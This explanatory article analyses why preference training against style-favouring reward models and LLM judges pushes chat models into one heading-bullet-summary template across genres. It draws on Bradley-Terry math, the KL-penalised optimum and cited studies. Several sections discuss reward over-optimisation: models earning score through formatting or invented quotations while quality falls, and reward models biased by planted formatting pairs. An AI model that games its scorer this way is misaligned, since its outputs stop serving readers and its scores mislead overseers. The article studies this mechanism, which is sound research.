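# Why writing optimised for a style-rewarding judge collapses into one template

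## What it means for varied writing to collapse into one template

Template homogenisation occurs when different kinds of text come to share one structure. It can arise in large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, when developers train them to write answers that score highly. The structure, or template, usually consists of headings, bullets, bold phrases and a closing summary, and can hold any content.

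A chat model whose writing has collapsed into one template might answer four different requests with the same headings, bullets that open in bold, and closing summary: instructions for assembling a bookcase, a local newspaper report of a council vote, a letter to a friend whose father has died, and a short story about a lighthouse. This format harms the instructions least. Headings help someone who is assembling the bookcase, but bullets instead of numbers hide the order of the steps, and the summary is unnecessary. The format harms the news report more, because a reporter puts facts in descending order of importance so that a reader can stop anywhere, and headings of equal rank hide that order. It ruins the letter almost completely, because a heading such as "Ways to cope" makes a personal letter about a death read like a leaflet. The story depends on how events unfold over time and on what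 the writer holds back, and a closing summary gives away what the reader should have worked out alone.

Bullets as such are harmless. What suffers here is genre fit, meaning how well the form of a text suits its kind and purpose.

### Genre and register

Linguists have more exact terms for kinds of text. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, treat register and genre as two ways of looking at the same writing. An analyst of register counts the words and constructions that are frequent throughout a variety and explains them from the situation of use: who addresses whom, by what means and for what purpose. An analyst of genre looks at the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter begins and ends. A genre feature may occur only once, often at the very start or finish, and convention keeps it there more than function does. (Biber and Conrad reserve "style"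 for the preferences of particular authors or periods. Research on language models uses the word loosely, for anything to do with form.)

The template's headings and summary replace the conventional frame of a letter or story. Its bullets probably also change the grammar of the body, since they favour clipped noun phrases over sentences with "I", "you" and past-tense verbs.

Few registers have unique features. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and fewer nouns, because two people in the same place talk to each other about their own lives while a news writer addresses nobody in particular. Recognising a register therefore requires counting how often its features occur. Biber and Conrad also insist that the situation comes before the features. People use pronouns and questions because they are talking to someone. A writer who settles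 on headings and bullets before knowing whether the job is a eulogy or a manual reverses that order.

In 1988 Douglas Biber turned this idea into a measurement. He counted 67 grammatical features in texts from 23 registers and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups features which rise and fall together. *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (2012), a chapter from the online edition of his book, explains that the method assumes features that keep occurring together share a communicative function. The analysis produced six such groups, called dimensions, and Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) reprint the weights in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* The first dimension runs from involved to informational writing, with contractions at one end (weight 0.90) and nouns at the other (−0.80). The second separates narrative from other texts, and its largest weights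 include past-tense verbs (0.90) and third-person pronouns (0.73). A text's score on each dimension is a weighted sum of its feature counts. A letter of condolence would probably lie well towards the involved end of the first dimension, and a story would probably score high on the second.

### How a model comes to please a scorer

A scorer is whatever assigns the score that developers maximise: a human rater, a reward model or an LLM judge. The raw material is usually the preference pair, two answers to one prompt with a mark against the better one. The Bradley-Terry model converts such choices into scores by assuming that

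probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

A reward model outputs a score of this kind for a single answer. Developers train it on many pairs, adjusting it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts, and it needs no such training. The prompt often includes a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet and that add up to a score. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) covers further designs, including models that compare two answers directly and critics that generate an assessment, and finds a bias towards bold text or lists in several of them.

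The Bradley-Terry formula also gives the size of such a preference. Most people would call it a mild preference if raters chose an answer in the template over a plain one with identical content 60 times in 100. A reward model that fits this preference exactly will score the template answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the plain one. This difference is a style bonus, the part of a score that comes from a text's form rather than its quality.

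The simplest way for a developer to use a scorer is best-of-n, which means generating n candidate texts and keeping the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model, but it can change the output drastically. If one draft in five uses the template and drafts that use it always outscore the others, the best of 16 drafts will use it 97 percent of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. It doesn't use a score, but if the examples were selected by best-of-n, they already reflect the scorer's biases. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model, which is the model before optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the scorer scores them,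 and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without a constraint, these updates can move the model far from sensible prose, so developers commonly add a KL penalty, which discourages it from moving away from the reference model.

Many developers use several of these methods in a row. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose makers released a copy of the model after each stage, and two of its three lines pass through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. (The last stage for those two lines has no KL penalty, so the formula below does not describe it.)

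### What training with a KL penalty aims at

The KL penalty rests on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its probability under the reference model, taken over the answers that the new model gives. Training maximises the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the charge. A small β means strong optimisation. For any one prompt the best possible result is

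new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(score/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the objective for one prompt to zero, under the condition that the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of the new probability then equals the logarithm of the old one, plus score/β, plus a constant. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that this maximiser is unique. It also notes that physicists call the form the Boltzmann distribution, and that Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) derived it in control theory before language model researchers did.

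The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. An answer that had zero probability still has zero probability. Two answers with the same score keep their old ratio, so the formula alone does not reduce variety among equally scored answers. When scores differ, β has a large effect, because halving it squares the factor. DPO aims at the same optimum. It inverts the formula, treats β times the log-ratio of new to old probability as the score, and fits that to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model.

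Even the mild 60-to-40 preference has a strong effect. The example below assumes that content plays no part and that the template earns its 0.41 in every genre. The reference model's figures are invented, and the rest are calculated.

| Share of answers in the template | Reference model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly instructions | 60% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| News report | 5% | 29% | 75% | 99% |
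| Condolence letter | 2% | 13% | 54% | 99% |
| Short story | 1% | 7% | 37% | 97% |

The reference model's instructions and stories are clearly different. At β = 0.05 that difference has almost disappeared, even though no rater had more than a slight preference for the template. The formula treats each prompt separately and has no term that makes a letter resemble a manual. The rows converge because they all get the same bonus. If the scorer instead deducted 0.41 for bullets in a letter, letters would move away from the template just as fast.

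Actual training only approaches this optimum, and it can end with a narrower range of outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small β drives it towards ever fewer outputs, which are all valid but lack most of the reference model's variety. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction, and its argument concerns pass-or-fail scores.

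### Three failures that people confuse

Mode collapse occurs when a generator, given the same prompt repeatedly, produces mostly a few of the many acceptable outputs. Template homogenisation occurs when its answers to different kinds of prompts follow the same template. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a proxy score after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. To detect over-optimisation, researchers need to track the proxy score alongside a gold score, which is a better, independent score used only for checking.

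When a model with mode collapse answers each of the four requests sixteen times, its sixteen stories are near-copies of one another, with the same keeper and the same storm, and its sixteen letters share one set of sentences. Each can still be a proper story or letter, and independent readers may like them.

Now suppose the sixteen plots have nothing in common and each letter recalls something different about the dead man, but every answer has headings, bullets and a summary. This is template homogenisation, even though the content varies widely. The gold score need not have fallen either. If the earlier model rambled and got its facts wrong, readers could prefer the new answers overall and still wish the letters were formatted like ordinary letters.

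Over-optimisation can leave both variety and form intact. If the scorer over-rewards vivid detail, for example, the sixteen versions of the news report still differ and still read as news reports, but they begin to contain invented quotations. These raise the proxy score while lowering the gold score.

Some of this separation appears in real models. Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen answers to each of 500 story prompts and found that variety of meaning fell by about 63 percent between the base model and the fully trained versions, while the trained versions' stories won more than 97 percent of comparisons with the base model's. This looks like mode collapse without loss of quality, although the comparisons were judged by an LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, which may itself reward style, and Karouzos and colleagues treat its verdicts as supplementary. They also cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found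 that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowers variety both within the answers to one input and across inputs. The fall across inputs is closer to template homogenisation, though a narrower vocabulary could also cause it.

### How to measure variety and register

The most direct evidence of the template is the number of headings, bullets and bold phrases per hundred words, or the share of answers that contain any of them, though neither figure measures content.

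Distinct n-grams measure variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, the words or word-pieces that a model handles, and the basic measure is the number of distinct n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so Karouzos and colleagues correct for length by computing U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)), where U is the number of distinct n-grams, T is the total number and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the number of distinct items expected from T random draws from the vocabulary. They average the result over runs of one to five tokens.

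Embedding distance measures variety of meaning. An encoder, a network trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, turns each answer into a vector. The distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is near 0 when the answers all mean the same thing and near 1 when they are very different.

The Vendi score converts those similarities into an effective number of different outputs. For K answers, it is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the K × K matrix of cosine similarities divided by K. Sixteen identical answers score 1, eight copies each of two wholly unrelated texts score 2, and sixteen wholly unrelated answers score 16. Because the score uses the same vectors as embedding distance, agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

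These measures can move in opposite directions. On the story prompts, the corrected n-gram measure for Olmo 3's reasoning version rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among sixteen dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. The trained model told fewer different stories in more varied words, so an n-gram count alone would have shown a gain in variety.

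All three of these measures, as Karouzos and colleagues apply them, compare answers to the same prompt, so a model can get a high Vendi score even if it uses one template for everything. Detecting that requires comparing genres to see whether letters, reports and stories still differ in format as much as they did before training, or as much as human ones do. Biber's dimensions allow the same comparison for grammar. Nieth and colleagues compare whole collections of texts on all 67 features at once, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance whose true value is zero only if models and people use the features in the same proportions and combinations. None of their seven models matched human writers in any of five registers.

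Grammatical counts can also miss layout entirely. Biber's list includes no headings or bullets, and Nieth and colleagues replaced the line breaks and indents in their web-scraped human texts with single spaces before counting. They also found the feature counts stable only from about 400 tokens, which is longer than many letters of condolence. The free software in *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the length problem, because it can record simply whether each feature occurs in a stretch of 100 tokens. It covers 96 features, including Biber's 67.

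### Four explanations

One explanation is that scorers favour the template whatever the genre. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five LLM judges strongly favoured text with headings, bullets and bold over plain prose with the same content. Another explanation is that maximising any score narrows output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from pursuing the highest average score, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. A model may also learn one way of answering from its training data and prompts, before any scorer is involved. Or readers may really want the shared format, and scorers that reward it may reflect that preference.

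## The case that the scorer's taste is the cause

People who blame the scorer for the template start from a simple sum:

score = quality + style bonus

A model can raise its score by writing better answers or by adopting the form that earns the bonus. Training rewards points from either source equally, so the model gains the easier ones first. Better content is hard to find and doesn't transfer between tasks. A more accurate account of a council vote doesn't improve a set of assembly instructions, but headings, bullets and a closing summary can be added to both. *From Lists to Emojis* explains the spread of formatting in much the same way, saying that a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its answers.

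The KL penalty measures how much easier one change is than another. If a share p of the reference model's answers have some feature, a model that gives only answers with that feature, in their old proportions, has a divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference model. As an invented example, suppose one answer in five uses the template and one in a thousand is a full point better in content. Always using the template gives a divergence of ln 5, or about 1.6, while giving only the better answers gives ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With a style bonus of 1, the switch to the template adds 0.8 to the average score and the switch to better content adds about 1, but the template incurs less than a quarter of the penalty.

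### A worked example with three genres

A scorer that penalises poor genre fit can spread the template almost as far as one that ignores genre. In an invented example, the style bonus is 1 in every genre, and the scorer subtracts the template's full loss of genre fit, which is 0 for instructions, 0.3 for a news report and 0.8 for a condolence letter. The net margin in favour of the template is therefore 1, 0.7 and 0.2. At the optimum, training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of the template by exp(margin/β).

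| Share of answers in the template | Net margin | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.0 | 60% | 80% | about 100% | about 100% |
| News report | 0.7 | 20% | 33% | 99.6% | about 100% |
| Condolence letter | 0.2 | 2% | 2% | 13% | about 100% |
| *Mean loss of genre fit* | | *0.03* | *0.04* | *0.13* | *0.37* |

The scorer deducts 0.8 from every letter written in the template, yet at β = 0.02 nearly every letter still uses it. If readers get nothing from the bonus, this is over-optimisation on a small scale. Form's contribution to the average score rises from 0.25 in the reference model to 0.63, while the average loss of fit grows from 0.03 to 0.37.

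The sign of the margin decides the outcome. As β shrinks, exp(margin/β) grows without limit if the margin is positive and falls towards zero if it is negative. A margin of zero leaves the share unchanged. So the template stays out of a genre at every β only if the scorer's net margin there is negative. If the loss of fit in letters were 1.2 instead of 0.8, their margin would be −0.2, and at β = 0.1 the template's share would fall from 2 percent to 0.3 percent.

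A template that is rare in the reference model takes over at a lower β, but it still takes over. It reaches half of all answers when β equals the margin divided by ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 0.5 for the news reports and 0.05 for the letters. If the reference model had used the template in only one letter in a million, the template would still reach half of the letters at a β of about 0.014.

In best-of-n sampling, if a template draft always beats a plain one, the template's share of the winners is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is its share of the drafts. For letters, p is 2 percent, which gives 28 percent at n = 16 and 73 percent at n = 64. The real shares would be lower, because the template's margin is only 0.2 and a plain letter with slightly better content would often win.

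Best-of-n also can't move a model very far. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that the resulting divergence from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and 3.2 for 64. Putting every letter into the template would require a divergence of ln 50, or 3.9. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and the paper found that it produced much higher divergences in practice.

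### Planting a taste for bold and lists

The early experiments used models that are small by present standards, but they tested the mechanism directly. *From Lists to Emojis* began by deliberately biasing reward models toward formatted answers. It took UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers rated by GPT-4, and removed the examples that contained bold text or lists. It then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer labelled "preferred". It measured the resulting bias on 200 pairs for each kind of formatting. These pairs also differed only in formatting, so an unbiased scorer would choose the formatted answer half the time.

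A small amount of biased data was enough to strengthen the reward model's preference for bold and lists. When planted pairs made up 0.7 percent of the training data, the preference for bold rose from 57.5 percent to 88 percent. With only 0.14 percent of planted pairs, the preference for lists rose from 51 percent to 71.5 percent. The reward model with the 57.5 percent preference already favoured bold slightly, even though its preference data contained no bold text.

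The researchers then used a reward model with both biases to pick the best of n answers from Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model from Meta. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. These gains are modest. If the reward model had always preferred bold text and the chat model had been equally likely to use it on every prompt, picking from four drafts would have raised the bold share to 89 percent. So either content often outweighed the bonus for bold text or, on many prompts, the chat model never produced a bold draft. The shares also rose under the reward model with no planted pairs, so the planted bias can't account for the whole increase.

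Training had a larger effect. Here the researchers started from a plainer model that had only been through SFT, and compared three ways of training it with the same doubly biased reward model. Offline DPO generates answers once, has the reward model rank them, and trains on the ranked answers. Iterative DPO repeats those steps, using new answers from the current model each time. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

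| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT) | 0.4% | 27% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The share of answers with bold text rose from almost zero to about a quarter. Iterative DPO became as biased after its first round of 20,000 prompts as offline DPO did after 60,000, so repeated writing and scoring seems to matter more than the amount of data. This fits the theory that the scorer's taste is the cause, because a model that trains on its own latest answers produces more formatted ones each time, and the scorer keeps rewarding them.

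The bias can arise without anyone planting it. An earlier public model, trained by iterative DPO from the same starting point but with an ordinary reward model, used bold in 41.5 percent of answers and lists in 48.7 percent. Scorers in general use at the time had strong preferences, which varied from one scorer to another. On the matched pairs, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version 89.5 percent of the time and the list version 76 percent, counting ties as half. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately, favoured bold in 98 percent of pairs and had no preference about lists. Zephyr, a chat model that can also serve as a scorer because it was trained with DPO, favoured plain text over bold.

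*From Lists to Emojis* also gives two examples in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A once A had bold text or a numbered list. B was slightly more rigorous in the first, about the length of a building's shadow, and had more depth in the second, about the last word anyone will speak at the end of the world. If the score is the sum of quality and a style bonus, the bonus was larger than the gap in quality in both cases. These two selected examples show that formatting can reverse GPT-4's preference, but not how often it does.

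These figures are all averages over general instruction prompts. They establish that scorers reward formatting and that training amplifies the effect, but they don't measure letters or stories separately, so the loss of fit in the three-genre example is still an assumption.

### A taste that the labels did not show

An experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues at Google suggests that a reward model can reward a style more than its raters did. They trained reward models on human choices between assistant answers, then used PPO to train a small chat model against these scorers. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected answers, so the raters showed no visible preference for lists. After training, lists made up roughly half of the chat model's answers in several runs.

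The experiment mainly tested whether averaging five reward models would cancel out their mistakes, as it should if each model makes different ones. To make the five as different as possible, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained each one from scratch with its own random seed. Averaging generally helped. In summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n with the averaged scorer beat the starting model in 90 percent of comparisons, against 85 percent with a typical single reward model, as judged by a larger reward model.

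Averaging five reward models didn't prevent lists. The share of answers written as lists rose to about half under the average, as it did under three of the five models used singly. Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by where the models disagree. Their disagreement is a good warning near the boundary between good and bad answers, where they have plenty of training data. Optimisation moves the chat model's answers away from that region to one where none of the reward models has much data and all of them extrapolate in the same direction, so they agree and their agreement looks like confidence.

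The scorer's taste can arise inside the reward model without a matching preference in the labels. This makes the scorer more central to the explanation, and it makes the taste harder to predict, because a developer who checked whether raters preferred lists would have found nothing wrong.

Other scorers in the same study led to different kinds of writing. When a reward model scored summaries of Reddit posts for general quality, the summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. When another scored summaries of news articles for factual consistency with the article, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

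### Older cases of over-optimised text

Strong optimisation had produced stranger results a few years earlier. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from human comparisons. An appendix to their paper includes summaries from when they optimised too far. These all followed one peculiar template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and, in one sample, a closing plea of "pls halp". Human raters are unlikely to have wanted any of this. Yet in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus was impressed by how well the template could compress almost any post that asked for advice, a property that makes a form easy to reuse.

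*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reproduced over-optimisation in a simulation with a true score and a learned proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues later found it with reward models trained on real human choices. In some of their reinforcement learning runs, the score used for training kept rising while a larger reward model's score fell. An LLM judge that had never seen the preference data detected more of these declines than the larger reward model did, which suggests that a reference score built from the same data as the proxy can miss some of them.

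The best-known example is an anecdote that *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributes to Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. He recalled that researchers there once accidentally over-optimised a model against a scorer for positive sentiment. The model's text then eventually arrived at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. Usually the story led there by plausible steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

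The story is second-hand, and Christiano said that the team had tried only prompts from a collection of fiction. Still, it shows two effects that the sum predicts. Texts with different beginnings converged on one destination because it scored well for all of them. The destination also matched the scorer, since rewarding cheerfulness produced weddings rather than bullet points. From this case, janus guessed that a model may first acquire a separate favourite output for each kind of prompt, and that these merge into one as optimisation continues. The three-genre example is similar, with the genres collapsing one after another as β falls. No experiment in the post tests the guess.

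### Raters who prefer the familiar

None of this explains why human raters would favour one form in the first place. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and that they judge text which is easy to process as truer and better. Raters should therefore favour conventional answers over unusual ones that are just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. As a measure of how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, assigns to it. The score then becomes

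score = true quality + α × log(reference probability),

where α is the strength of the bias and the base model also serves as the reference model. (The original equation includes a noise term that depends only on the prompt. It is the same for every answer, so it cancels.)

Putting this score into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty adds a factor of exp((α/β) × log(reference probability)), which is simply the reference probability raised to the power α/β. Combining the powers gives

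new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

If α is zero, this is the ordinary formula. If α is positive, the exponent is above 1, and the more typical of two equally good answers becomes even more likely relative to the other. With an exponent of 3, an answer that was twice as likely as an equally good rival becomes eight times as likely. A request for a joke has many acceptable answers of about equal quality, so the bias decides among them and the most conventional joke comes to dominate.

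*Verbalized Sampling* checks that α is positive using 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. The more probable answer in a pair tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

This is good evidence that the bias exists, or at least that raters prefer answers to which base models assign high probability. It is weaker evidence of the bias's size. Two equally correct answers can differ in quality, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimate also uses log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. At β = 0.1, applying an α of 0.57 to the whole answer would give an exponent of 6.7, but applying it to the per-token average would give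 only about 1.03 for a 200-token answer.

A better reward model would not remove the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward that captures raters' preferences perfectly also captures their bias, and that more preference data doesn't change this. It also warns against treating collapse as inevitable, because some models are more varied than the texts they should match.

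Typicality bias explains mode collapse better than it explains the use of one template across genres. If raters reward what is familiar for the kind of text in front of them, the bias should make letters more like ordinary letters and stories more like ordinary stories. Each genre would become more uniform, but the genres would remain distinct. A typical letter of condolence, for example, has no headings, so the bias should not add them.

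A rare format can still gain if its texts are more predictable, because the exponent applies to each individual text and not to each format as a whole. Suppose 98 percent of a model's letters are plain and spread evenly over a million possible texts, while the other 2 percent use the template and are spread evenly over only a thousand. Each template letter is then about 20 times as likely as each plain one. An exponent of 2 raises the template's share from 2 to 29 percent, and an exponent of 3 raises it to 89 percent. The HelpSteer test doesn't show whether template letters really are that much more predictable.

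### How easily formatting sways LLM judges

LLM judges now do much of the work that human raters used to do, so the judges' tastes matter too. Zhou, Huang and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, a test that covers twelve biases, for *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026). They ran it on eleven LLM judges and seven reward models, though not every bias applied to the reward models.

Zhou and colleagues call their formatting test "beauty bias". They started with pairs of answers in which human annotators had preferred one. A language model rewrote both answers, removing attractive formatting from the better one and adding it to the worse one while changing the content as little as possible. A second, stronger model then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers kept only the 304 pairs for which it picked the same answer as the humans. The test measures the share of a judge's correct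 verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting.

That share ranged from 12 percent for Kimi-K2, a general-purpose model, to 62 percent for Auto-J, an older model trained specifically for judging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 22 percent of its correct verdicts this way, more than it lost to any of the other eleven biases. The reward models lost between 20 and 50 percent. General-purpose models mostly did better than specialised judges. Zhou and colleagues also found that models that reason before answering were more resistant across all the biases. They name length, position and formatting as the most persistent biases.

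Accuracy on ordinary comparisons was a poor predictor of how often biases changed a reward model's verdicts. Two of the reward models each judged about 83 percent of the original pairs correctly, but across all the biases that applied to them, one changed 23 percent of its correct verdicts and the other changed 11 percent.

Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise. Across all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118. Rewriting a pair evidently changes verdicts in both directions, so the raw percentage overstates the bias of the better judges. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may well do better.

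For the argument about the template, the larger gap is that the test doesn't separate genres. A judge could reward headings in an explanation and penalise them in a letter, and its average would look the same as that of a judge with a uniform taste. The first judge would keep the genres apart. Only the second would make them converge, provided that its bonus exceeded the loss of fit. (Whether human readers share the judges' taste is a separate matter, and if they do, part of the bonus is really quality.)

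### The objection from correct rewards

The main objection to blaming the scorer's taste is that output also narrows when the reward is correct, for example when it only checks whether an answer is right. If a scorer with no taste in style can produce collapse, then collapse doesn't require a biased scorer.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* shows how readily people blame a familiar cause when a model repeats itself. It mainly discusses text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same "there is no one answer to this question" reply to many odd questions, including whether bugs are real. In the post, janus originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, then added a correction after learning that OpenAI had apparently not trained the model that way. OpenAI had described the actual method as similar and based on the same human feedback data, so the raters' taste may still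 have influenced the model through that method.

The objection shows that the scorer's taste can't explain all loss of variety, but it doesn't explain why the surviving form consists of headings, bullets and a summary. A check for correct answers gives the same score to a bulleted answer and a plain one if both are correct. The best evidence that the scorer's taste shapes the form comes from *From Lists to Emojis*, which ran offline DPO on one chat model with the same prompts and four different reward models. Extra bold in the reward model's data led to extra bold in the trained model's answers, and a reward model biased towards both bold and lists increased both. Only the scorer differed between the runs, so it must have caused the difference in form.

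The planted bias did not cause all of the formatting. In the same experiment, bold and lists also increased under the reward model with no planted bias, and the chat model already used plenty of both before training began.

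## The case that maximising any score is the cause

A model's writing can narrow even when its scorer has no bias towards any form, because a scorer usually grades one text at a time and training maximises the average grade. A thousand condolence letters that each score 8 points average 8 whether they take a thousand forms or one, so variety doesn't raise the average. Any difference in score between forms does change it. If a plain letter scores 8 and a letter that opens with a memory scores 7.9, a model that writes half of each averages 7.95, and it can reach 8 only by never writing the second kind.

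Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, state a proposition they call almost trivial: without a KL penalty, the model that maximises the score gives only answers with the highest score. If 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another, and the reward model reflects that split exactly, the trained model always gives the first. They call the near-total neglect of minority preferences "preference collapse". They find that standard training with a KL penalty can also produce it in extreme cases, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so a more accurate reward model would not solve the problem.

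### What the optimum looks like

Part of the KL penalty rewards variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that subtracting the divergence is the same as adding the entropy of the new model's answers, which is highest when all answers are equally likely, and the average log-probability of those answers under the reference model. The entropy term is the only part of the objective that rewards variety directly, and it is multiplied by β, so a small β makes the term small.

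*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) works out how much variety survives at the optimum. As in the three-genre example, a score gap between two forms multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(gap/β).

At the optimum, forms that score equally keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so a perfectly fair scorer neither increases nor reduces concentration among good answers. If the reference model writes 99 of every 100 good letters in the same form, the trained model will too, and lowering β won't raise the rarer form's share. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-scoring answer to have a high probability.

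If the scores differ even slightly, a small β produces a single peak. Suppose two answers were equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe that value of β as commonly used. A training run that collapses this way has optimised its objective correctly, which is why their title includes the words "designed to".

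GX-Chen and colleagues also used a small simulation with two good answers to test when a rarer but higher-scoring answer overtakes a more common one. The common answer scored 0.75 and the rare one scored 1, with reference probabilities of about 1.7 percent and 0.3 percent. The formula predicts that the higher-scoring answer should overtake the other at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it did so between 0.15 and 0.10.

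*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* derives the same optimum but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, the optimum does too. The proof is sound, but its standard for avoiding collapse is very weak. A model can meet it while giving an answer a probability of 1 in 10^43, which is too small for anyone ever to see that answer.

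Some researchers blame the direction of the divergence instead. Reverse KL, the usual version, averages over the new model's answers, while forward KL averages over answers from the target distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) holds that reverse KL makes a model settle on one peak of the target and that forward KL would make it cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can fit the target under either direction, and if the target has one peak, a perfect fit has one peak too. They also find that a forward KL penalty has its own optimum, which can be just as concentrated.

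### How a slight majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, connect the optimum directly to the raters. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and these are the only two answers, the best result of either reinforcement learning with a KL penalty or DPO is

new probability of A ∝ reference probability of A × p^(1/β),

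with 1 − p in place of p for answer B. The result follows from the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the score gap between A and B at ln(p/(1 − p)). Dividing the gap by β and exponentiating it raises the odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power.

The table gives the calculated share of answers in the majority's preferred form when the reference model uses both forms equally.

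| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A preference of 55 to 45, which many people would put down to chance, becomes 88 to 12 at β = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.05. Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. (These values assume that scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a β from one project means little in another that scales its scores differently.)

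Slocum and colleagues apply this to word choice, arguing that even when people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the trained model will use one of them nearly all the time. The table only partly supports this. An exactly even split doesn't change the reference model's ratio, and a 51-to-49 split at β = 0.1 raises the preferred word's share only to 60 percent. For the model to use one word nearly all the time, people must prefer it more clearly or β must be at the bottom of the usual range.

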